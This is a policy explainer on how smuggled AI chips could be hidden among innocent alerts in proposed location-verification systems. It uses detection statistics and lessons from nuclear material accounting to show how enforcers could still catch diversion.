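# How diverted AI chips could be hidden among false alarms

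## How chip tracking works and why it raises false alarms

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best known are the data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, administers and enforces the restrictions. Diversion means moving an export-controlled chip to a place or user that BIS has not authorized.

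Smugglers divert chips in large numbers, and members of both parties in Congress want exporters to adopt location verification, meaning any method of checking that an exported chip is where it should be. Such a system would flag chips that stop responding or turn up in the wrong place. Most of those chips would probably be broken, unplugged or in the middle of a permitted move. Investigators would have to work out which alerts point to smuggling, and a smuggler may exploit this. A small theft can pass for an ordinary breakdown, and a flood of false alerts can keep investigators from the one caused by smuggling.

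### From the factory to the data center

A chip usually changes hands several times before anyone switches it on. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, told Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*) that US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but do not make them in the United States. This makes it harder for US officers to notice a diversion or step in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces the sales routes. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others go to server builders, among them Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Super Micro, or to resellers, who get their stock from a handful of big distributors. The resellers are numerous, small and scattered around the world.

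Legal responsibility weakens along this chain. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert them. BIS interprets "knowledge" fairly strictly, so exporters must ask questions when a deal shows warning signs and may not deliberately avoid information. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but BIS may need help from a foreign company's government to check its books, and it cannot count on getting that help.

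The records that BIS holds do not show which chips are in a given building today. License applications and export filings give quantities and intended users, which add up to a running total of shipments. The ordinary record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs, though one class of pre-approved data centers must keep them and report twice a year. BIS also relies on trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and some on-site checks abroad. Its budget is small and its technology is old. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little.

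Smugglers use the part of the supply chain that BIS sees least. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald described the usual pattern, in which a shell company or distributor legally imports GPUs into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. A shipment can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

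### How many chips go missing

Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. Tavenner gives a figure of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025, but attributes it only to "one estimate". The closest match is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Its median estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent interval of 211,000 to 1,086,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives a very similar number, 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, rather than in chips. Epoch AI's median in that unit is about 660,000, because many of the smuggled chips are newer and more powerful than the H100.

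Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips have been diverted to China. On the export side, its researchers collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, discounted them for error, and scaled them up to account for undiscovered cases. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of gray-market vendors by the volume each one handles. The median estimates were roughly 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively, which is decent agreement given how uncertain the inputs are.

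The least certain input is the detection probability, the chance that a diversion comes to light under present methods. Epoch AI estimates it at 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. The central value relies on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud because no one has measured the probability for chips. Known allegations come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, so the crude total is 375,000 if 80 percent of diversions are detected and 3 million if 10 percent are. Epoch AI's discounts and resale data narrow that range, but not enough to show whether smuggling is a minor or a main source of China's computing power.

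Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. One is the alleged diversion of servers by people at Super Micro. The other is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by late 2025, while Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites found hardware equivalent to about 86,000. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The gap was found by comparing import records with the on-site count, without any signal from the chips.

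Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled.

### Timing a reply

Satellite positioning looks like the obvious way to follow a chip, but GPS signals do not get through data-center walls and are easy to fake. The leading alternative is ping-based location verification, also called delay-based, which IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, already picked out as the most promising approach. It goes like this:

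1. The chip carries a unique cryptographic key, which modern AI chips already have. A firmware update lets the chip use that key to answer queries from outside.
2. A landmark server, meaning a trusted machine at a known address, sends the chip a short challenge and starts a clock.
3. The chip sends back a reply authenticated with its key, so the server can tell which chip has answered.
4. The server stops the clock. Nothing travels faster than light, so the round-trip time sets a ceiling on how far away the chip can be.
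5. Whoever runs the system compares that ceiling with the chip's registered location.

The distance d between a chip and a landmark server satisfies d ≤ c × t / 2, where t is the round-trip time of a message between them and c is the speed of light. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds 150 kilometers to the maximum distance. For example, if a chip is registered in southern Malaysia and the server is in Singapore, a reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometers of the server, which rules out mainland China. A reply after 40 milliseconds puts it within 6,000 kilometers, a range that includes both Malaysia and Beijing.

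A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, because a congested network or an indirect cable route adds delay just as distance does. No reply proves even less. Many of a ping-based system's flags would therefore mean only that it had failed to confirm that a chip was in the right place, not that the chip was in the wrong one.

Precision depends on having landmark servers close by. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports a tracking law, gives an accuracy of about 50 miles. A single server can place a chip within that distance only if the signal's round trip takes roughly half a millisecond, though overlapping circles from several servers can narrow the area further. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware work at under $1 million and the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, so money is not the main obstacle. Researchers have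 already run a rudimentary version on H100 chips. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that determined adversaries can distort the timing or compromise a landmark.

The larger weakness is that a chip can answer a ping only when it is installed, powered and connected to a network. Smuggling mostly happens in transit, on established trade routes, so a chip diverted between the port and the data center may never answer. The server can't distinguish it from a lawful chip that is still in storage or switched off. US authorities have tried to track chips in transit by other means. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relays a Reuters report that they hid tracking devices in selected server shipments. Pings also can't reach data centers that keep their machines off outside networks for security, and the CAIS Action Fund suggests on-site audits for those. Even a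 correct location doesn't show who is using the chip.

### CSET's review of the methods

Pinging is one of several ways to track chips. The fullest comparison is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They sorted the methods into five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation mechanisms. The last category covers satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pinging. They then assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

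Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. Every other method failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. Of the two that passed, CSET prefers pinging, which was more cost-effective in its simulations, and would have inspectors follow up on the leads.

Avellar and Grunewald, by contrast, rate the effectiveness of random return requests as high. An owner would have a day or two to ship a specified chip to a US embassy or similar office, much like what CSET calls a mail-in inspection. Avellar and Grunewald concede that staff would have to spot replicas and swapped serial numbers, so the disagreement may depend on how much one trusts them to do so. The two groups agree on pinging.

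CSET endorses location verification with reservations. It expects the technique to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but also writes that its shortcomings "have received insufficient attention to date". Feldgoise told Tavenner that no enforcement effort will stop all smuggling, and that the broad aim is to find and break up the large rings. On that view, alerts are leads that people still have to investigate.

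### Alerts and their innocent causes

An alert is a record that a chip or site has departed from its expected state, before anyone knows why. Many lawful events would trigger one. A power or network outage cuts off contact with a whole site at once. A technician removes a faulty GPU and sends it away for repair. An owner moves servers to another approved building before the registry is updated. A data center changes its network provider, so replies take a longer path and the chip's estimated location area expands across a border. A buyer keeps new chips in storage until there is power to run them. Of these causes, Avellar and Grunewald give a number only for repair. They cite a study at a US supercomputing center, which found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 450 replacements a year. This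 illustrative figure assumes that other operators resemble this one, and it excludes chips that only go offline for a while.

A false alarm is an alert with an innocent cause. The false-alarm rate is the share of lawful chips, sites or periods that raise an alert, and it can vary greatly depending on which of these is counted. Suppose a company runs 10,000 lawful chips at 20 sites, and each site sends one chip for repair in a given month, which raises an alert. The monthly false-alarm rate is 0.2 percent counted by chip and 100 percent counted by site. Both figures are correct, but a regulator who is given only one will get a distorted picture of the system.

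The alarm threshold is the level of anomaly above which the system raises an alert or an investigator takes one up. For a chip that has stopped reporting, it might be a number of days of silence. A one-day threshold would raise false alarms for every long power cut, while a 30-day threshold would avoid most of those but give a smuggler a month's head start. Alerts above the threshold go to triage, which means deciding which to investigate, in what order, and which to close unexamined. An agency with BIS's resources would have to close many unexamined.

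### Where things stand in December 2026

No US law yet requires location verification, but the Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in May 2025, would. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. As of December 9, the act is part of the House's final version of the annual defense bill, which Congress is on track to pass in the coming days, The Business Times reports.

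The drafts of the act differ, and negotiators could change the terms before passage. The version as introduced gave Commerce 180 days to impose the requirement. The March 2026 committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows up to a year and lets Commerce choose among several kinds of mechanism, including pinging and periodic on-site audits. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment to the defense bill that opens with an assessment of which mechanisms could work. If the one-year limit survives, a mandate need not take effect before late 2027. The CAIS Action Fund points to a clause that bars reading the act as requiring a kill switch. An alert would therefore take up investigators' time, but the act would not require anyone to shut down the chip.

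The reporting duty matters most for false alarms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) requires a company with an export license to tell BIS promptly if it "obtains credible information" that a chip is not at its licensed location, or that someone has diverted it to another user, tampered with it, or tried to tamper with it. An August 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) keeps the same triggers. According to a summary by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), by March 2026 the bill directed Commerce to write a rule implementing the duty.

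A chip that stops responding does not by itself trigger a report. It may have been moved or may have failed, and someone at the company has to decide when the lack of response amounts to credible information. Companies that want to keep their customers would therefore do much of the triage before BIS heard anything. The license holder may also have lost track of the chip several sales earlier. CSET wants a single body to know each chip's intended location and do the reporting, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

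In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, as opt-in software that let customers monitor their chips across data centers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in, though Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia began requiring emerging cloud providers outside the United States to install it, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and communication delays to estimate their location. On December 3, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed the system to help detect and prevent smuggling, and added that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

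No government has yet run a mandatory chip-tracking system, so no public false-alarm rate exists for one. The closest equivalent is Nvidia's new requirement, which is a supplier's condition and is just over a week old. For now, any false-alarm percentage that supporters or opponents of the act cite is an assumption.

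## What it means to hide diversion within the false-alarm rate

A smuggler hides diversion within the false-alarm rate when the anomalies caused by diverted chips are too few, or too ordinary, to stand out from those that lawful owners produce. Even when the tracking system records every silent chip correctly, investigators can still have no reason to treat the diverted ones differently. Even an accurate false-alarm rate would not show how many diverted chips could go unnoticed.

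A smuggler can hide a few diverted chips in the total number of anomalies. If about 1,000 lawful chips fall silent in a typical month, 40 diverted chips would raise the total to 1,040, which still looks normal, so nobody asks the smuggler to explain any particular chip. A smuggler can also make an individual alert look ordinary. This works if an investigator asks about that alert and accepts an answer such as a repair, whatever the month's total. Decoy alerts can help a smuggler even if no one believes them, because someone has to spend time investigating them. Falsifying the location measurement so that no alert arises is a separate problem of security, which IAPS lists as a requirement alongside reliability and accuracy.

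### The detection formula

The problem of the total has an exact solution, which comes from nuclear safeguards. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975), in *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, derived it for material unaccounted for (MUF), the difference between the nuclear material on a plant's books and the amount its operator measures. The same reasoning works for a monthly count of chips with anomalies:

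1. The enforcer counts the chips that had an anomaly and subtracts the average for a lawful month. What remains is the excess.
2. In lawful months the excess varies around zero. Its standard deviation, σ, measures the spread. When many small causes add up to the total, the excess roughly follows a bell curve.
3. The enforcer sets an alarm threshold and investigates any month in which the excess is above it. Only a surplus of anomalies points to diversion, so the test is one-sided.
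4. The threshold fixes the false-alarm rate, which here means the share of lawful months that cross it. On a bell curve the threshold is z × σ, and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent requires a z of 1.645.
5. Diversion that adds M anomalies moves the whole curve up by M and leaves its width unchanged. The chance that the excess crosses the threshold is then:

detection probability = Φ(M/σ − z)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With no diversion, M is zero and the formula gives the false-alarm rate of 5 percent. When M equals 1.645σ, the chance of detection is 50 percent. For a 95 percent chance, M must be about 3.3σ. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) gives the same figure for nuclear plants.

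In Avenhaus and Nakicenovic's scheme, crossing the threshold starts a second stage of inquiry into whether the alarm was justified. "Detection" in the formula therefore means only that the total triggers an alarm, not that anyone has proved diversion or found the chips.

How much diversion the total can conceal depends on how much the number of false alarms varies from month to month. The average number does not appear in the formula, though it determines how much work investigators have. If exactly 1,000 lawful chips fell silent every month, an enforcer who knew this would notice a single extra one. If the number varied between 700 and 1,300, a hundred extra would be hard to see.

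M also counts anomalies rather than diverted chips, so a chip that stays in its approved building while a prohibited customer uses it adds nothing to M. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving either a US company or an intermediary with ties to China.

### A fleet of 100,000 chips

Suppose, for illustration, that an enforcer tracks 100,000 chips and each lawful chip has a 1 percent chance per month of raising an alert because of an innocent anomaly. This is the false-alarm rate per chip. If all the chips are lawful, an average of 1,000 raise an alert each month. The enforcer sets a threshold for the monthly total so that only 5 percent of months without diversion exceed it, which is the false-alarm rate per month. By moving the threshold, the enforcer can keep the monthly rate at 5 percent whatever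 the per-chip rate is.

If chips fail independently, σ is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31.5, and the threshold is 52 chips above the average. If smugglers divert 50 chips in a month and each causes one anomaly, the total exceeds the threshold with probability Φ(50/31.5 − 1.645), or 0.48, even though the diverted chips cause only about one alert in 21.

Now suppose that shared outages often silence many chips at once, raising σ to 150. The probability of detecting the same 50 diverted chips falls to 0.095. The false-alarm probability is still 0.05, so diversion makes an alarm less than twice as likely, and an investigator learns little from one. When failures are independent, diversion makes an alarm nearly ten times as likely.

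Modest clustering is enough to have this effect. If the average stays at 1,000 alerts a month, but 220 of them come from outages that each silence 100 chips (2.2 outages a month), the spread is about 150. That gives the smuggler almost five times as much cover with no increase in the average number of false alarms. A bell curve fits such lumpy data less well, so the formula becomes a rough guide.

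If the monthly chance of an innocent anomaly instead rises from 1 to 4 percent and failures remain independent, false alarms quadruple but σ only doubles, because independent variation grows with the square root of the count. The detection probability falls to 0.20, which is still twice as high as in the fleet with shared outages, even though that fleet has only a quarter as many false alarms.

| Illustrative fleet of 100,000 chips | Average false alarms per month | σ per month | Detection probability, 50 chips in one month | Detection probability, 600 chips over 12 months |
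|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of anomaly, independent failures | 1,000 | 31.5 | 0.48 | above 0.99 |
| 4% chance of anomaly, independent failures | 4,000 | 62 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 1% chance of anomaly, shared outages | 1,000 | 150 | 0.095 | 0.31 |

Clustering also matters more as fleets grow. If failures are independent, the spread in the number of false alarms is only about three times larger for a fleet ten times larger, so a smuggler can hide a smaller share of the fleet. But a faulty firmware update or a broken landmark server could affect chips at many sites together, and the spread would then grow almost in proportion to the fleet.

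The σ of 150 could be much too high or too low, because it is unknown how strongly real outages would cluster. CSET recommends that regulators let companies choose their own methods during a testing period, before BIS decides whether to mandate a method. That period would be a good time to measure the spread as well as the average.

### Adding up the months

An enforcer can also test the yearly total, by which time a smuggler who diverts 50 chips a month has taken 600. If innocent variation is independent from month to month, the diverted total grows twelvefold over the year, while the standard deviation of the innocent variation grows only by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. If the enforcer accepts false alarms in 5 percent of lawful years, the detection probability rises above 0.99 when chips fail independently, but only to about 0.31 when the monthly standard deviation is 150 chips. In the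 second case, the enforcer would need roughly eight years of data to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion.

Testing more often does not help detect slow diversion. Burr, Bonner and colleagues note in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* that a single yearly test is more likely to detect a slow loss than frequent tests during the year, although frequent tests are much better at detecting an abrupt one. The yearly test is also better at detecting slow diversion in the illustrative fleet. Suppose the enforcer runs twelve monthly tests and raises their thresholds so that only 5 percent of lawful years produce any alarm. The chance of at least one alarm over the 600 chips is then 0.86 with independent failures and 0.12 with shared outages, compared with above 0.99 and 0.31 for the yearly test.

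A test on fixed yearly totals is less likely to detect a diversion that straddles two years. In the 2015 paper, Burr and colleagues consider a loss that a yearly test would detect with probability 0.95, and split it evenly between two years. Each half then has an even chance of escaping detection, so the probability of detecting at least one half is 0.75. A running total that does not reset at the end of the year recovers some of the lost detection probability. One version, Page's test, adds each period's excess to a running sum, subtracts a fixed allowance, and never lets the sum fall below zero, so that earlier lawful periods cannot offset a new loss. In their simulations, combining Page's test with a yearly test detected the split loss with probability 0.88, at the same yearly false-alarm rate.

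These methods all work poorly when errors persist. Adding up months helps because innocent surpluses and shortfalls tend to cancel out, while diversion always pushes the total upward. But a lasting innocent disturbance also pushes the total in the same direction every month. Suppose the enforcer's old data suggest a 1 percent chance of an innocent anomaly, but the fleet has aged and the real chance is now 1.05 percent. Each month's total will be 50 chips too high on average, just as if smugglers were taking 50 a month, and collecting more months of the same totals will not distinguish the two.

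An enforcer who knows that such drift is possible has to allow for it with a wider spread. If the totals of any two months have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of an n-month total is:

σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

For the fleet with a monthly σ of 150, a correlation of only 0.1 lowers the twelve-month detection probability from 0.31 to 0.20, and no amount of further data can raise it above 0.28. If the correlation is 1, so that a disturbance carries on unchanged, the yearly test has a detection probability of 0.095, the same as the monthly test.

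Shared errors also make σ hard to estimate. If a thousand chips go down together, an enforcer has observed one outage, not a thousand. The overview by Burr and colleagues gives figures for the equivalent problem in nuclear inspection, where an inspector has records from three earlier periods with ten measurements in each. To be 99 percent sure that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than 5 percent, the inspector has to set the threshold at 2.52 times the estimated spread when the errors common to a whole period are a quarter the size of the independent ones, and at 4.23 times when they are four times the size. If that higher multiplier applied to the fleet with a σ of 150, its threshold would be about 635 chips above the average instead of 247. An enforcer with a new tracking system, little history and a strong wish to avoid false accusations could therefore miss far more diversion than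 the basic formula implies.

### Checking chips one by one

AI chips, unlike plutonium in solution, have serial numbers, which weakens the case for worrying about totals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes licenses that identify the chips, their recipient and any intended transfers, so that officers on a visit can compare the chips they find with a declared inventory. With such records, an enforcer can ask where each of the 1,050 silent chips is, without having to decide whether 1,050 is too many.

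Checking even part of the list would be effective. Suppose 50 of the 1,050 chips are diverted, and the enforcer picks 100 at random and determines whether each was diverted. The chance of finding at least one diverted chip is over 99 percent. With only ten checks it is still 39 percent, about four times the chance of detecting the diversion from the monthly total when outages cluster. These figures are also illustrative, but they show why the enforcer's ability to check specific chips is a serious objection to the idea that a smuggler can rely on numbers alone.

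A silent chip cannot authenticate itself, so an investigator trying to find out what happened to it has to rely on paperwork, the owner's word or a visit. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there, and BIS's running totals of shipments do not provide one. The reporting method may not provide one either. Newsroom America lists company attestations among the mechanisms the Chip Security Act would allow. If a company attests only that its chips are where they should be, BIS has no list of silent chips to sample from.

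Smugglers can also deceive inspectors during a visit. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already on their way to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to check the labels for signs of tampering, because a serial number identifies a chip only if someone can tell that the two belong together.

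Identity can also be used to divide one large total into many small ones. Suppose the illustrative fleet consists of 50 sites with 2,000 chips each and independent failures. Each site would have about 20 innocent anomalies a month, with a spread of about 4.5. If all 50 diverted chips come from one site, its count jumps from about 20 to about 70. A site-by-site test will almost certainly raise an alarm, even with thresholds high enough to keep false alarms across all 50 sites to 5 percent of lawful months.

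The result reverses if one chip disappears from each site. The site tests then have about a 10 percent chance of raising an alarm, compared with 48 percent for the fleet total. Burr and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated 14 streams of data from a nuclear plant. A test based on the most suspicious stream was better at detecting a loss from one place, while a test that averaged all the streams was better at detecting a widespread loss. An enforcer would want to run both kinds of test, and to group chips by owner and reseller as well as by site, since one reseller's chips may be spread over many buildings. Every added test uses up part of the false-alarm rate the enforcer will accept, so each test's threshold has to rise.

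### Diverted chips stay missing

Most innocent anomalies end, for example when the power returns, a technician installs a replacement, or the owner updates the registry after a move. A diverted chip does not come back online at its licensed location, so a smuggler who gives a temporary excuse needs another when the first expires.

An enforcer can use this by counting only the chips that have been missing for a long time. In the illustrative fleet, suppose 5 percent of innocent anomalies last more than 90 days. About 50 lawful chips would then pass the 90-day mark each month, with a spread of about 7 if they fail independently. Adding 50 diverted chips would double the count, and the probability of detection would be close to 1. Shared outages would hide far fewer diverted chips than they do in the monthly total, because most would end long before 90 days.

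A lasting error could still distort the count of long-missing chips. If 10 percent of innocent anomalies lasted more than 90 days, instead of 5 percent, the count would double without any diversion. But the enforcer would have about 100 chips to consider instead of 1,050, and could investigate a much larger share of them. If half the chips on the list were diverted, five random checks would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one diverted chip. Tracking both how long anomalies last and which chips they involve is therefore much more effective than tracking either alone. A smuggler who relied only on noise in the total count would probably not escape an enforcer who tracked both and followed up.

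Some innocent explanations, however, permanently account for a chip's failure to respond, such as an owner's declaration that the chip is dead or obsolete. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes verified decommissioning for such chips, similar to the disposal of chemical or nuclear materials, so that no one can quietly resell them. Without that check, a false declaration would remove a chip from the list of missing ones.

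Waiting also gives smugglers more time. At 50 chips a month, they would have taken about 150 before the first chip passed the 90-day mark. If the buyer was only a shell company, it might have disappeared by then, and the enforcer would know exactly which chips were gone but have no one to question.

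## How nuclear inspectors met the same problem

Nuclear inspectors have been looking for theft among innocent losses since the 1960s, often in materials that have no serial numbers. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts their civilian uranium or plutonium to bombs. The agency calls these checks safeguards. Inspectors use cameras and seals, but their main tool is a form of bookkeeping called material accounting.

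### Balancing the books

A plant operator measures all the nuclear material on site, records what enters and leaves over the following months, and then measures the stock again. The material unaccounted for is then:

MUF = opening inventory + inputs − outputs − closing inventory

For example, a plant that starts with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 190 should have 60 left. If the operator finds only 57, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kilograms.

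The IAEA distinguishes between two kinds of site. At sites that handle only countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result indicates a problem that needs investigation. At sites that handle powders and liquids in bulk, MUF is rarely zero even when nobody has stolen anything, because every weighing and laboratory analysis is slightly off. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) list other innocent causes in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*: powder sticks in the cracks and corners of equipment, scrap and waste are hard to measure, and some operators are incompetent.

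Measurement errors grow with the amount of material a plant handles. The IAEA expects the standard deviation of a balance to be about 0.3 percent at a plant that makes uranium fuel and 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic analyzed a reprocessing plant near Buffalo, New York, where the standard deviation of MUF over six months was 4.1 kilograms of plutonium. About nine-tenths of the variance came from measuring material entering and leaving the plant, and very little from measuring the stock.

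If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 percent of lawful six-month periods, the alarm threshold for that plant is 6.8 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. By the detection formula, losing 8 kilograms in one period would have about a 62 percent chance of raising an alarm.

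### Two ways to divert and two tests

Avenhaus and Nakicenovic describe two strategies for an operator who wants to divert material. The operator can take it, report honest measurements, and hope that inspectors blame measurement error for the shortfall. Or the operator can falsify the measurements so that the books balance, and hope that inspectors do not notice the false entries.

Inspectors test for the first strategy by comparing MUF with a threshold. To test for the second, they remeasure a random sample of batches and subtract their results from the operator's figures for those batches. They scale the differences up to the whole plant to get a total called D, which they compare with its own threshold. An alarm on either test leads to further inquiry. Inspectors need both tests because false records can bring MUF close to zero, and accurate records will agree with the inspectors' measurements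 however much plutonium is missing.

The two tests together must stay within one limit on false alarms. If inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of any false alarm in a lawful period, and the tests are independent, each test can have only about a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm. Avenhaus (1981) analyzed the two tests under the same kind of limit in *Nuclear Material Accountancy and Data verification (The MUF-D-Problem)*.

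An operator can also mix the strategies, taking some material openly and covering the rest with false records. Inspectors do not know the mix, so Avenhaus and Nakicenovic have them assume the one that is hardest to detect and set the thresholds that work best against it. This guarantees a minimum detection probability, since any other mix would be easier to detect. In the Buffalo example, the hardest mix to detect made each part roughly equally large relative to the errors in its own test.

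Suppose both tests have a standard deviation of 4.1 kilograms and the operator diverts 10 kilograms. If the operator relies entirely on measurement error to hide the loss, the chance of at least one alarm is 0.69. If the operator hides half the loss that way and half by falsifying records, the chance falls to 0.41. Inspectors could instead run only the MUF test and use the whole 5 percent false-alarm allowance for it. This would raise the chance of an alarm in the first case from 0.69 to 0.78, but an operator who hid the whole loss by falsifying records would be no more likely to trigger an alarm than an honest one.

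Chip smugglers have much the same choice. They can let diverted chips go silent and be mistaken for broken ones, or they can make the chips appear to be still in place, as prosecutors say the men in the Super Micro case did with replica servers. An enforcer who only counts silent chips has an equivalent of the MUF test but not of D.

### Sudden and gradual diversion

An abrupt diversion removes a significant quantity, or a large share of the stock, at once. A protracted diversion removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period, normally a year. Abrupt diversion needs a fast response because the IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into finished bomb components in 7 to 10 days.

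The IAEA aims to detect an abrupt diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium still in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Cochran (2005) objects in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that converting the material for use in a weapon would take less than a month, and that even detection within 7 to 10 days would leave no time for diplomacy.

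As with the illustrative chip fleet, a single test at the end of the year is better at detecting protracted diversion, but testing after every inventory (sequential testing) can reveal an abrupt diversion months earlier. In *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, Avenhaus (1982) judged the procedures against both patterns wherever possible, because inspectors don't know which one a diverter will choose.

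Sequential tests can detect a loss only as quickly as inventories supply the data. In 1990 Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that weekly inventories would make it possible to detect the abrupt loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week. For weekly figures, an operator would have to use instruments to estimate some of the material while it was still in process, and the value of the tests would depend on how accurate those estimates were.

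The British reprocessing plant Thorp shows how far practice can fall short. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, recounts that in 2001 its operator and European inspectors described near-real-time accounting there as fully operational. In 2005 staff found that a pipe had leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kilograms of plutonium, more than 20 significant quantities. Although nobody was trying to hide the leak, it went on for eight months before the accounting staff noticed the loss. They still noticed it before the safety instruments gave any sign, but another month passed before anyone confirmed the leak.

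### Goals that large plants could not meet

In 1977 an expert advisory group gave the IAEA numerical goals for its planning. Inspectors should have a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5 percent. The false-alarm rate here is the share of lawful accounting periods that raise an alarm. Cochran notes that the agency accepted these values as provisional guidelines, not requirements. Slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) still cite the IAEA glossary for the 5 percent figure.

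Miller calculated what the goals would mean for a plant like Rokkasho in Japan, which was designed to reprocess 800 metric tons of used fuel a year. The smallest loss that its accounts could reliably reveal is:

E = 3.29 × δ × A

Here δ is the relative measurement uncertainty and A is the amount of plutonium passing through the plant between inventories. The detection formula gives the factor 3.29 for a 95 percent detection probability and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. For an uncertainty of 1 percent and one inventory a year, Miller calculated 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities.

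The same figures imply a standard deviation of about 75 kilograms. If someone took 8 kilograms over the year, enough for one bomb, the chance that the annual accounts would trigger an alarm would be about 6 percent, compared with 5 percent if nobody took anything.

The IAEA acknowledged that it could not meet the original goal at such plants and for a time used a relaxed one, based on what its measurements could detect. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency had lowered the standard to fit the safeguards. Lyman reports that the relaxed goal was gone from the agency's criteria by 1991, possibly to raise standards or to conceal how poor the accounting was. According to a less pessimistic analysis from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a plant handling 1,500 kilograms of plutonium a year would miss the goals for protracted diversion but could meet them with added design features.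 Plants several times larger would need still more of these features.

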